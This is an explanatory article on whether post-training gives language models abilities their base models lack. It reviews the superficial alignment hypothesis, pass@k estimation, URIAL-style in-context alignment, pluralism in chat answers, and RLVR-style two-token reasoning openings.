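# Do aligned language models produce anything their base models cannot?

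## What it means for a base model to be unable to produce something

A large language model is a program that continues text, and developers build one in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of web pages, books and code. This produces a base model, which doesn't reliably answer questions. After a question, it may write an answer, more questions as if from the same exam, or a forum signature. Post-training is all the later training that shapes how the model answers. It turns the base model into an assistant that replies in a helpful format and declines some requests, or into a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before giving a result. An aligned model is one that developers have post-trained to give the answers people want.

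Some researchers think post-training mostly makes a model more likely to write what its base model could already write, while others think it teaches the model new things. A lot of money now depends on the answer. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI together use their computing power. In that estimate, pretraining's share falls from 67% in early 2024 to 7% at the end of 2026, while the share of post-training and reinforcement learning rises from 5% to 55%.

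### How a base model writes

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. At each step the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The program draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole text is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it.

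Almost no token gets a probability of exactly zero. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) attributes this to the training penalty, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so training leaves a little probability on everything, including nonsense.

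In practice, people often prevent a model from sampling unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens at each step, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both set the probability of every other token to zero. Hewitt and colleagues report that GPT-2 large, an early OpenAI model, gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 in a document that starts with "Donald". With p set at 0.95, "Trump" is the only word left, so the model cannot write about Donald Duck. The same model can do so when it samples from all tokens. A model's support, meaning the set of outputs to which it gives more than zero probability, therefore depends partly on a sampling setting that is independent of what the model learned.

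### What the later stages add, and where their text comes from

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the same kind of training on a much smaller set of example answers. Usually those answers come from outside the model. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) used 1,000 of them: 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, 200 that they wrote themselves, and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. But the recipe for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, as Lambert describes it, includes a round of SFT on filtered answers that the model itself had generated.

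In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The language model writes the answers itself, and the judgements of them come from outside. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the second model and trains the language model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. If other models or people wrote the pairs, the language model also trains on outside text.

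Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the method behind most reasoning models, and the strictest case for this question. As Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, the model attempts a problem, an automatic check returns 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training makes the correct attempts more probable and the others less so. The usual algorithms train only on attempts that the current model has just made, so the only outside input is the problems and the answer key. Developers sometimes add a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from their starting values.

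Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Yue and colleagues treat it as different in kind from RLVR because the training text comes from outside the model. Recent practice makes this distinction harder to draw. According to Lambert, several developers in 2026 train a set of specialist teachers from one shared model, then merge them into a student from that same model by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teachers correct it.

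Mid-training comes between pretraining and these later stages. It is ordinary next-token prediction on a large amount of selected outside text, often code, mathematics and material formatted as instructions and answers.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis and its critics

Zhou and colleagues named one side of the dispute the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model acquires nearly all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which of the formats it has already seen to use when talking to users. If alignment is mostly a matter of format, a small set of examples should be enough. In the spring of 2023, they used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning, to train LLaMA, a base model with 65 billion parameters, for chat. Human judges preferred its answers to GPT-4's or rated them equal in 43% of comparisons,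 and did the same against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, split the hypothesis into three claims: that all knowledge comes from pretraining, that post-training is largely about style and adds no new capabilities, and that a few examples are enough to get its full effect. They then tested it on tasks with right answers, fine-tuning one copy of Llama-3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 grade-school maths problems. On a maths test, the first scored 14.7% and the second 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared the two sets of answers, using the prompt from the LIMA study, it preferred the LIMA-trained model's chattier, mostly wrong answers 84.4% of the time. Such preference scores evidently don't separate style from competence, which weakens the 2023 evidence considerably.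 They also found that formatting mistakes levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept falling as the number of examples rose into the thousands.

That last result is less decisive than it looks, because a model that reasons better after 7,000 examples may have learned to reason, or it may have learned to do reliably what it previously did only occasionally. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for both possibilities when they write that models improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively". They call the hypothesis an over-simplification at best.

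The Interconnects newsletter essay *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* argues that post-training extracts and amplifies behaviour latent in the base model, a process researchers call elicitation. But it rejects the word "superficial", because the results can include long chains of reasoning and large gains on hard tests. It adds that it is hard to tell when a skill is entirely new, and that it is safer to assume the model encountered it in pretraining.

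Part of the disagreement is over what words mean, so "cannot produce" needs a careful definition. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, point out that "knowledge" and "capabilities" were never defined. Supporters of the hypothesis could therefore cite small datasets, small changes to the weights or clever prompts, whichever they liked, while critics could take the same words to mean that performance would level off quickly.

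### Why the literal question has a trivial answer

In the literal sense of "can", a base model can produce anything its aligned version can. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Invisible Leash* that softmax without truncation gives every token a positive probability, so every finite text that the generation rules allow has a positive probability too.

A nonzero probability of producing an answer is too weak a test of what a base model can do, because even a machine that picks tokens at random passes it. If a base model gives each token in a 200-token answer, roughly a paragraph, a probability of 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of 0.5 to the power 200, or about 6 in 10^61. In practice, nobody will ever see that answer by sampling. A machine picking blindly from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would also produce it eventually, with a probability of about 1 in 10^940 per attempt.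 Yue and colleagues likewise concede that blind sampling would find a correct solution given an astronomically large number of tries.

The tiny number doesn't show inability either. Imagine a model that at each of 200 steps chooses between two equally likely tokens. It has about 1.6 × 10^60 possible answers, every one with a probability of about 6 in 10^61. All of them might be correct, being so many ways of wording the same explanation, and then the model succeeds every time. The probability of one particular string says next to nothing about whether a model can get something across. What counts is the total over all acceptable answers:

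s(x) = the sum of P(y | x) over every acceptable answer y to the prompt x

Wu and colleagues define success for a question in this way. Programmers had the same idea earlier. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex, stopped comparing generated programs with a reference solution and ran them against tests instead, because a vast number of different programs can do the same job. A program can check whether code or a mathematical answer is acceptable, but a person has to judge advice or an essay, so s(x) is then only as definite as that person's judgment.

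### Counting successes with pass@k

Researchers cannot add up the probabilities of 10^60 strings, so they sample answers from the model. The standard measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability s on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − s)^k.

The real s is unknown. Drawing k answers once and looking for a success gives a noisy figure, so Chen and colleagues draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and calculate

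pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over all problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from the n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers that are all wrong. Their ratio is the chance that a random handful of k contains no correct answer. With four answers of which one is correct, there are six possible pairs and three of them contain it, so pass@2 is 0.5. Putting the observed rate of one in four into the simpler formula gives 1 − 0.75², or about 0.44. The shortcut is biased, as Chen and colleagues show, and on average it comes out too low.

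According to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), the formula requires that the n answers be independent draws from the model and that n be reasonably large relative to k. Because the score is an average over problems, a model that scores higher at one attempt can score lower at a thousand. A model that solves 30% of the problems on every attempt and never solves the rest scores 30% at one attempt and at a thousand. One that solves every problem 2% of the time scores 2% at one attempt and practically 100% at a thousand.

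The chance that repeated sampling reveals an ability depends heavily on the model's success rate per attempt. At a success rate of 0.002, 1,024 attempts produce at least one success about 87% of the time. At one in a million, the same number of attempts produces a success only about 0.1% of the time, and an even chance of a single success takes nearly 700,000 attempts. If all 1,024 attempts fail, we can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 0.3%. After 8,192 failures, that upper bound falls to about 0.04%. No number of failures brings it to zero, so a claim based on sampling that a base model cannot do something means only that the model does it less often than the experiment could detect.

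### Four senses of "can produce"

Suppose a base model fails a competition problem 1,024 times in a row, and an aligned version of it succeeds on most attempts. Whether the base model counts as able to solve the problem depends on what the experimenter is allowed to do next.

In the narrowest sense, a model can produce something if it does so within a sampling budget. The experimenter fixes a prompt and a number of attempts, and looks for one success. Wu and colleagues make this exact by counting a question as accessible when its success rate is above a set threshold. The sampling settings are part of the definition because they affect the result. For one Codex model, the best temperature, which controls how random the samples are, was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. Chen and colleagues and Yue and colleagues both sample with top-p at 0.95, so some answers in their experiments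 have a probability of exactly zero. Our base model has failed in this narrow sense, at least at 1,024 attempts.

In a more generous sense, a base model can produce something if some prompt gets it to. Base models are sensitive to how a text begins, and a few worked examples or a well-made preamble can completely change what follows. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count results of this kind as one of the three main arguments for the superficial alignment hypothesis, since prompting leaves the weights unchanged. Yue and colleagues deliberately withheld such help from their base models. The models often rambled, but with enough samples they still produced correct and properly formatted solutions. A prompt can contain the answer, so a fair test uses one written without knowledge of the particular question, and preferably the same one for every question.

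A base model may also count as able to produce something if it can do so after a small adaptation, such as training on a few hundred examples or changing under 1% of its parameters. The reasoning is that so small a change could not have supplied the ability. Vergara-Browne and colleagues, who measure additions of every kind by the length of the program needed to make them, found no principled threshold for "small" and chose not to set one. The content of the adaptation matters as well as its size, because a hundred examples that spell out the missing trick could supply the ability themselves.

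The last meaning is that the ability is stored in the weights but out of reach of the methods tried. This may well be true of many abilities, but it is very hard to test, because eliciting an ability shows that some prompt or adaptation can reach it, and failing to elicit it doesn't show whether it is stored. The closest thing to a measurement is again from Vergara-Browne and colleagues, who found that strong performance was available from pretrained models but that getting all of it could take gigabytes of additions. A gigabyte can hold about a billion characters of text, so it is no longer clear whether the ability was in the model or in the addition.

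A study can find, without contradiction, that a base model can do something in one of these senses but not in another. Much of the apparent conflict in this field comes from using different senses.

### Facts, skills and behaviours

What an aligned model is supposed to have gained also matters, because the same test means different things for different gains.

Facts are usually short, and short answers are easy to get right by luck. If a model guesses at random which year of the last hundred an obscure treaty came into force, it will almost certainly name the right year at least once in 1,024 attempts, even though it doesn't know the date. For facts, the useful question is whether the model prefers the right answer to the plausible wrong ones, and a large sampling budget hides that.

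Skills are procedures that work on many inputs, such as long division or debugging. Lucky successes are less of a concern here because a program that passes a good set of tests is hard to write by accident, although a maths answer can be right even when its derivation is wrong. Repeated sampling is best suited to testing skills, but it doesn't show whether a model that succeeds once in 500 attempts has the skill or only has parts of it that it occasionally combines correctly.

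There is rarely any doubt that a base model can produce behaviours such as refusing a dangerous request or admitting ignorance. The web is full of refusals, and a base model will sometimes write one. Pass@k at a large k would score an assistant that refuses 999 times in 1,000 much the same as one that refuses once in 1,000, but the difference is very important to users and safety testers. Alignment therefore contributes mostly by making such behaviours likely. Zhou and colleagues included just 13 training examples with some degree of toxicity or malevolence, and the resulting model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts.

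### Which model is the base?

All of this assumes a clear distinction between the base model and what came after, and that distinction has become less clear. Even ordinary web text contains question-and-answer forums and worked solutions. Chen and colleagues wrote their test problems by hand because GitHub, the source of their training code, already held solutions to many existing problems. They counted more than ten public repositories with solutions from a single programming contest site.

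Mid-training further blurs what counts as a base model. *OctoThinker* (2025) notes that the term has no precise or widely agreed definition and reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job advertisement in mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically with more specialised data that often includes instructions. The Interconnects essay counts the same phase as part of post-training. Developers' practices also vary. According to *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, the makers of Yi-Lightning used the last 12.5% of its training tokens for a phase that gave more weight to high-quality data and introduced early instruction tuning, before post-training began. A "base" model taken after such a phase has already had some training in following instructions.

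Some studies use starting models that are even further along in training. Yue and colleagues use true pretrained models for mathematics, but for code and images they compare RLVR models with models that had already been instruction-tuned or distilled, because reinforcement learning straight from a base model is unstable for those tasks. In their main experiments, Wu and colleagues use a small Qwen model already distilled from DeepSeek-R1 as the "base". These comparisons isolate what RLVR adds to a model already trained to reason, so they provide little evidence about what a model fresh from pretraining could do.

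Whether the superficial alignment hypothesis appears to hold can depend on the stage at which a developer uses the training data. A developer with 10,000 worked algebra solutions could use them for SFT and get an aligned model that solves problems its base could not. If the developer instead used them in the last weeks of mid-training, the base model could already solve those problems, and the alignment would look superficial. The finished assistants might be equally good at algebra. An outsider usually cannot tell which happened because, as Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) complain in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, the make-up of modern pretraining collections is fundamentally unknown.

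## Prompting base models to answer like aligned ones

In-context alignment means putting instructions and a few example dialogues before the user's question so that a base model answers like an assistant. Most work on it concerns chat models trained with SFT or RLHF. The exception, at the end of this section, concerns reinforcement learning on mathematics.

### Comparing two models token by token

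The idea became prominent in December 2023, when Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for the places where a base model and its aligned version disagree. They had the aligned model answer a question, always taking its most probable token. At every position in that answer, they gave the base model the question and the answer up to that point, then checked how it ranked the aligned model's next token. They called a position unshifted if the base model also ranked that token first, marginal if it ranked it second or third, and shifted if it ranked it lower.

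Across 1,000 questions, Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model ranked the chat model's token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. At the other 7.8%, the token fell outside the top three and counted as shifted. Elsewhere the paper reports that 5% to 7% of tokens shifted for this pair and two others, whose aligned models (Vicuna and Mistral Instruct) had been through only supervised fine-tuning.

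The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic. "Thank", "However", "Here", "sorry" and "cannot" came up often, as did the first fragment of "Remember", which begins the reminder that chat models often put at the end of an answer. In one answer about dogs, the word "Chihuahua" and most of the details about the breed's weight and length fell at unshifted positions. The two models' predictions also became more similar later in an answer. After the first five or so tokens, the chat model's choice had an average rank below five in the base model's list. Lin and colleagues took these results as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis.

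Agreement on the next token is good evidence about style but weaker evidence about ability. The base model predicts each token from text the aligned model has already written, so it never has to start an answer or keep it on course. Agreement therefore shows that the base model can continue the aligned model's answer, which is easier than producing one itself.

Counting positions also treats every token as equally important. In an answer of 300 tokens, 8% is 24 places where the aligned model chooses a token the base model probably wouldn't. If those tokens are "Thank" and "Here", they matter little. But swapping "can" for "cannot" reverses an answer, and in a mathematical proof a single unlikely token may begin the step that the rest depends on. We therefore can't draw conclusions about reasoning from a low percentage of shifted tokens in chat answers.

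### The URIAL prompt

If alignment mainly changes a few stylistic tokens, a prompt that demonstrates the style should produce much of the same behavior. Lin and colleagues built such a prompt, called URIAL ("Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context ALignment"). It opens with a description of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, adapted from Llama 2 Chat's own instructions. Three questions with hand-made answers follow: one about types of renewable energy, one about how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and one asking for the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The answers begin by engaging with the question, set out numbered points, and finish with a friendly summary. The third declines and suggests better options. The prompt is 1,011 tokens long and is the same for every question.

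GPT-4 rated answers to 800 instructions from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT rated answers to 200 harmful requests for safety. With a bare question-and-answer template, the Llama 2 7B base model averaged 2.90. The URIAL prompt raised its average to 4.33, compared with 4.47 for Llama 2 Chat. With stronger base models, URIAL scored higher than the official post-training, by 4.63 to 4.44 for Mistral 7B and 4.74 to 4.67 for Llama 2 70B.

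Most of the gain came from the style of the examples. With ordinary examples that had short, plain answers, Llama 2 7B averaged only 3.18. This fits the hypothesis, but it also raises the problem that Raghavendra and colleagues later found with the LIMA evidence, that a language model acting as judge can rate chatty answers higher even when they are wrong. GPT-4's ratings for factuality also rose, from 3.56 with plain examples to 4.16 with URIAL. The longer format may draw out more accurate answers, or GPT-4 may just rate well-laid-out answers as more factual. Human annotators agreed with the GPT-based judgements in 87.8% of pairwise comparisons, but they may have the same bias.

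On safety, the Llama 2 7B base model scored 1.57 with the bare template, 4.29 with URIAL's three examples and 4.97 with eight, close to the chat model's perfect 5.00. The base model evidently could already refuse politely, and an example or two was enough to make that its usual response.

Lin and colleagues also found cases where an aligned model seemed to have lost knowledge that its base model had. Asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name, Mistral 7B with URIAL correctly answered that it had, while Mistral Instruct answered that it hadn't. But the open models were weak at coding and mathematics with or without URIAL, and Lin and colleagues wrote that such tasks might still need fine-tuning.

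### Later tests against fine-tuning

URIAL's strong results held up poorly on other models. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested it on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores answers to a question and then to a follow-up. They compared nine base models prompted with URIAL to the official aligned versions of the same models. On the first question, only two of the base models scored higher than their aligned versions. These were Llama 2 70B and the first version of Mistral 7B, both of which Lin and colleagues had already tested.

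The largest model was the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI let the researchers use. With URIAL, it scored 7.96 on the first question, while the released GPT-4 scored 8.96. The gap grew to about four points on the follow-up, where the base model scored 5.04 and the released model scored 9.03.

Llama base models prompted with URIAL went from slightly ahead of Meta's official chat models to more than a point behind in one generation. On first questions, the 70-billion-parameter base model with URIAL scored 7.61 for Llama 2 and 7.71 for Llama 3, while the chat version rose from 7.37 to 8.96. These scores don't show whether the newer post-training taught the model something new or only brought out more of what a better base model already contained.

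Part of the weakness on follow-ups comes from the prompt, since URIAL's examples all stop after one answer. Zhao and colleagues tried examples that included a second question and answer. The best of these prompts raised Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.71, against 7.73 for the official aligned version, and Mistral 7B v0.2's from 5.55 to 6.31, against 7.21. The base models could therefore already produce about half of the missing performance, which someone who tested only URIAL's prompt would have attributed to training.

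They also found that part of the improvement credited to URIAL came from its decoding settings. Lin and colleagues always took the most probable token and penalised repetition. With the same settings and no examples, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first questions, and URIAL added only 0.39. Much of a base model's poor performance in conversation seems to come from random sampling, which occasionally picks a poor token that the model then has to continue from. The fine-tuned version did about equally well whatever the settings. One effect of alignment, then, is to make bad continuations less likely, so that the model stays coherent even with random sampling.

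The content of the examples also mattered. When Zhao and colleagues kept URIAL's three answers but removed the questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.83, almost the same as with the full examples (6.95). When they kept both but paired each answer with the wrong question, the score fell to 5.69, lower than with no examples. In a longer prompt with six examples, mismatching the questions and answers lowered the score from 7.81 to 2.13 on a scale that starts at 1. The model copied the relation between question and answer as well as the tone, so it learned from the mismatched examples to answer a different question from the one asked.

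Comparing a prompted base model with an official chat model isn't quite fair to prompting, because developers train chat models on far more than three examples. Zhao and colleagues therefore compared prompting with fine-tuning on the same examples, using between 3 and 4,000 of them. With high-quality examples, the two methods scored almost identically on first questions. On follow-up questions, fine-tuning was clearly better, and the prompted models did worse than the base model given no examples. Adding more examples to the prompt stopped helping after 10 to 30.

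For single questions and small amounts of data, this confirms the superficial alignment hypothesis about as directly as any result could, since the base model gained no more from fine-tuning on the examples than from seeing them in a prompt. The result doesn't extend to larger amounts of data. If answers stop improving after 30 examples in the prompt, the base model may have reached the limit of what it can do, or only the limit of what it can learn from a prompt.

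### From one-sided answers to answers with both sides

Two models can both score highly with a judge and still give different answers. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024; conference version 2025) examined the content of the answers in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*. They first asked what alignment removes, because earlier work had found that aligned models give much less varied answers. They then asked whether a base model can be prompted to reproduce what its aligned version writes.

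The questions came from two datasets and had no single right answer. ConflictingQA has 434 short questions on disputed topics, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark. LIMA-OE has 50 open-ended questions from the LIMA data, such as who the greatest woman in history is, and leaves out coding and rewriting tasks. The Llama 2 7B base model, the same model with the URIAL prompt, and Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained with SFT and RLHF, each answered every question five times. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5.

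To measure variety, they reduced each answer to its set of distinct word stems, leaving out common words such as "the", and compared the sets in pairs:

similarity(A, B) = number of stems in both A and B / number of stems in A or B or both

A model's self-similarity is the average similarity over all pairs of its answers to a question. Answers that overlap substantially can still score low. If two answers have 100 stems each and share 50, their similarity is 50/150, or 0.33.

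| Model | Questions | Helpfulness | Factuality | Depth | Self-similarity | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | ConflictingQA | 2.21 | 2.30 | 1.49 | 0.17 | 37 |
| Llama 2 base with URIAL | ConflictingQA | 4.00 | 3.64 | 3.18 | 0.23 | 203 |
| Llama 2 Chat | ConflictingQA | 4.78 | 4.26 | 4.48 | 0.36 | 412 |
| Llama 2 base | LIMA-OE | 3.08 | 3.43 | 2.36 | 0.11 | 149 |
| Llama 2 base with URIAL | LIMA-OE | 4.34 | 4.56 | 3.46 | 0.24 | 261 |
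| Llama 2 Chat | LIMA-OE | 4.94 | 4.62 | 4.72 | 0.34 | 552 |

The chat model's answers were better, much longer and more alike, as earlier studies had found. But one long answer can contain the information in several short ones, so Lake and colleagues checked whether the chat answers had lost anything useful. They compared each base answer with a chat answer to the same question, using the word-stem measure and asking GPT-4 to rate from 1 to 5 how fully the chat answer covered the information in the base answer. Base answers that the chat model failed to cover tended to be unhelpful. They concluded that alignment mostly removes unhelpful content and combines the rest into one answer.

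That conclusion depends on GPT-4, which judged both the coverage and the helpfulness of what was left out. GPT-4 is itself an aligned model, so it may rate as unhelpful the same content that aligned models learn to leave out.

For ConflictingQA, GPT-4 also sorted the answers into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most of the base model's answers took one side, while the chat model answered "both" much more often and was more consistent across samples. Lake and colleagues say that alignment replaces distributional pluralism, in which a model gives different views in different samples, with Overton pluralism, in which each answer includes the range of reasonable views. Both terms come from earlier work on pluralism.

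This is a large change in what users see. Someone who asks a disputed question only once usually gets one side from the base model and both from the chat model. But the base model sometimes gives both sides too, so the change isn't evidence of a new ability.

### How much of the range do aligned answers cover?

An answer can give both sides and still leave out most of what people think. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this by having 1,208 participants, chosen to represent the United States, judge eight language models' answers to 60 questions. According to *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), the benchmark groups people by their opinion on each question, then averages each group's ratings, from 1 to 5, of how well an answer represents their view. Poole-Dayan and colleagues set the threshold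 for covering a group's view at an average of 4.

The eight models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 out of a perfect 1.0, and DeepSeek V3 did best. Roughly, an answer left well over half of the groups feeling poorly represented. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) notes that the more politically neutral models tended to score somewhat lower, with a moderate correlation. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* breaks real people's answers into separate claims and counts how many a model mentions. It found that coverage fell once a model knew what the user believed.

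Given these results, "Overton pluralism" is a generous description of what Lake and colleagues found. Their chat model presented two sides of yes-or-no questions instead of one, but nobody asked people whether either side matched their own view. The benchmark doesn't show that alignment narrowed the range of views, because it has no base model answers to the same 60 questions.

Such a comparison would also need to count bad answers. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that coverage should always come with a measure of validity. If H is the set of views that people hold or consider defensible and M is the set that a model produces, then

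coverage = |M ∩ H| / |H| and validity = |M ∩ H| / |M|

A base model sampled a thousand times might reach high coverage by writing almost everything, but its validity would be low if most of those answers matched no one's. Lake and colleagues claim that alignment raises validity with little loss of coverage.

### Recovering a particular aligned answer

The second half of their study bears more directly on whether alignment adds anything. They tried to make the Llama 2 base model write what Llama 2 Chat writes, using six kinds of prompt. One was ordinary URIAL with its human-written answers. Another kept the URIAL questions but used the chat model's answers. Three more used other questions from the test set with the chat model's answers. One of these chose the questions at random, another chose them for their similarity to the target question, and the third chose them because the chat model's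 answers to them resembled its answer to the target question.

The last kind added a hint. GPT-4 wrote a summary of the chat model's answer to the target question, and the base model saw that summary before it began. Each example in the prompt also had a summary, to show how to expand one. (The results call this condition "kNN Prompts and Summary Input", kNN meaning nearest neighbours, but the formula and the printed prompt both use URIAL's three fixed questions.)

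They drew five answers for each question and compared each answer with one from the chat model, using the same word-stem similarity as before. The table gives the results for ConflictingQA.

| What the Llama 2 base model had in its prompt | Best of five | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| URIAL with human-written answers | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| URIAL questions with the chat model's answers | 0.26 | 0.22 |
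| Random questions with the chat model's answers | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Similar questions with the chat model's answers | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Questions with similar chat-model answers | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| URIAL questions with the chat model's answers, plus summaries | 0.31 | 0.25 |

Llama 2 Chat's self-similarity on these questions is 0.36. On LIMA-OE the summary prompt did even better, scoring 0.33 against a self-similarity of 0.34. Lake and colleagues concluded that a base model can produce answers that are as similar to the chat model's answers as those are to each other, and that current alignment techniques "capture but do not extend" the useful part of the base model's behaviour.

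The numbers don't support so strong a conclusion. In the headline comparison, the base model's 0.31 and 0.33 are the best of five attempts, while the chat model's 0.36 and 0.34 are averages over pairs of its answers. Using the best attempt makes sense for testing whether the base model can get close, but then the chat model's best match should be used too. Lake and colleagues do plot the chat model's best matches in a histogram, and they describe substantial overlap with the summary condition. On ConflictingQA, the averages are 0.25 for the base model and 0.36 for the chat model. If the answers being compared are of equal length, these scores mean they share about 40% and 53% of their word stems, respectively.

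The summary is a bigger problem because it contains the substance of the answer the base model is supposed to produce. GPT-4 was prompted to include all the details needed to write a similar answer. In the printed example, Llama 2 Chat lists ten types of renewable energy, and the summary names all ten in the same order. A base model that expands this summary into ten numbered paragraphs shows that it can write like an assistant, but not that it would have thought of every type, such as green gas, on its own.

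Without the summary, the scores are much less impressive. In the cleanest comparison, between the two prompts that use URIAL's questions with the chat model's answers, adding the summaries raised the best-of-five score from 0.26 to 0.31, about half of the distance to 0.36. Choosing more relevant examples made no difference. Two competent answers to the same question will also share many words, whoever writes them. Mistral Instruct, an aligned model from a different company, scored 0.25 for its best match with Llama 2 Chat and 0.21 on average. With plain URIAL, the Llama 2 base model was no closer to its own chat version than Mistral Instruct was.

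Lake and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mistral 7B and found much the same pattern. The base model's best of five scored 0.29 with similar questions as examples and 0.35 with summaries, compared with Mistral Instruct's self-similarity of 0.35. They paired the first version of the base model with the second version of Mistral Instruct, which may have made the match a little harder.

Word overlap is also an imprecise test for new knowledge. Two answers with the same 200 stems, except that one gives a wrong date, have a similarity of 0.99, while two that say the same thing in different words can score close to zero. Lake and colleagues checked the measure by having GPT-4 rate matches from 0 to 2, where 1 means that only the content matches and 2 means that the format does too. The average ratings were 1.40 on ConflictingQA and 1.73 on LIMA-OE, from 30 questions each. But they did this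 only for the summary prompt, which supplied the content, so the ratings mostly confirm that the base model used what it was given.

The paper's quality ratings are better evidence for its view. With similar questions as examples and no summary, the base model scored 4.41 for helpfulness on ConflictingQA and 4.74 on LIMA-OE, against the chat model's 4.78 and 4.94. For factuality, it scored 4.02 against 4.26 on ConflictingQA and 4.66 against 4.62 on LIMA-OE. Adding the summary barely changed these scores. So the base model could write answers nearly as good as the chat model's without being told what to say, even if they weren't the same answers.

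That is a useful result about opinion questions and general advice, subject to the usual doubts about GPT-4 as a judge. It comes from 7-billion-parameter models and two sets of English questions, with coding excluded. This design can't show whether the chat model knows any particular fact that its base model doesn't, because nobody checked the answers claim by claim.

### Opening a maths answer with "Okay"

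Testing on mathematics avoids several of these difficulties, because answers can be checked automatically instead of judged by GPT-4, and a prompt can be far too short to contain a solution. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (October 2026), Wang, Dravid and colleagues fixed only the first two tokens of a base model's answer and let the model write the rest. They compared the results with those of models trained from the same base with RLVR and no SFT.

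For Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the opening was a full stop and a blank line (one token) followed by "Okay". On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, this opening raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt from 42% to 78%. The model's RLVR version solved 75%. For Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, the opening "Alright," raised the score from 72% to 87%, about the level of its RLVR version.

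They found these openings without using an answer key. A search that used one could have leaked some of the answers into the openings. They listed the 20 two-token openings that the base model was most likely to write on 30 training problems, sampled 16 solutions per problem after each one, and kept the opening whose solutions most often agreed on a final answer. They then used that opening for every problem in every test. On Olmo, it also raised scores on three other maths tests and one coding test by factors of 1.4 to 1.9, though on Qwen the coding score hardly changed.

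The solutions got longer, from an average of 4,800 tokens to 6,700 on Olmo, but length alone doesn't explain the gain. Some other openings produced answers twice that long and scored worse than no fixed opening.

RLVR training seems to have produced the same openings by itself. It raised the probability of Olmo's opening from 0.14 to 0.65 and of Qwen's from 0.04 to 0.58. When Wang and colleagues compared the base and RLVR models position by position, on text that the RLVR model had written, the KL divergence peaked at the first two tokens and stayed small afterwards. Lin and colleagues used the same method, and alone it would have the same weakness here. But Wang and colleagues also ran the missing experiment, in which they gave Olmo's base model only the opening of an RLVR answer and let it continue unaided. The base model reached the RLVR model's accuracy.

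This is the strongest result so far for the view that post-training makes existing abilities more likely to appear. For these two models, a two-token prompt achieved most of the first-attempt gain from RLVR, while other methods that get similar gains from base models need many samples per problem.

The effect of "Okay" is related to the base model's training data. Olmo's mid-training data includes worked reasoning written by other models, and 83% of these examples begin with "Okay". To test the connection, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a mid-training mixture and trained the model again. When its answers began with "Chicken", the retrained model scored 37.2% on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited mixture. In one case, the latter model responded to a problem by writing a different one about chicken nuggets. Similarly, after "step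 by step" was replaced with "duck duck goose", "Think duck duck goose" worked as an instruction.

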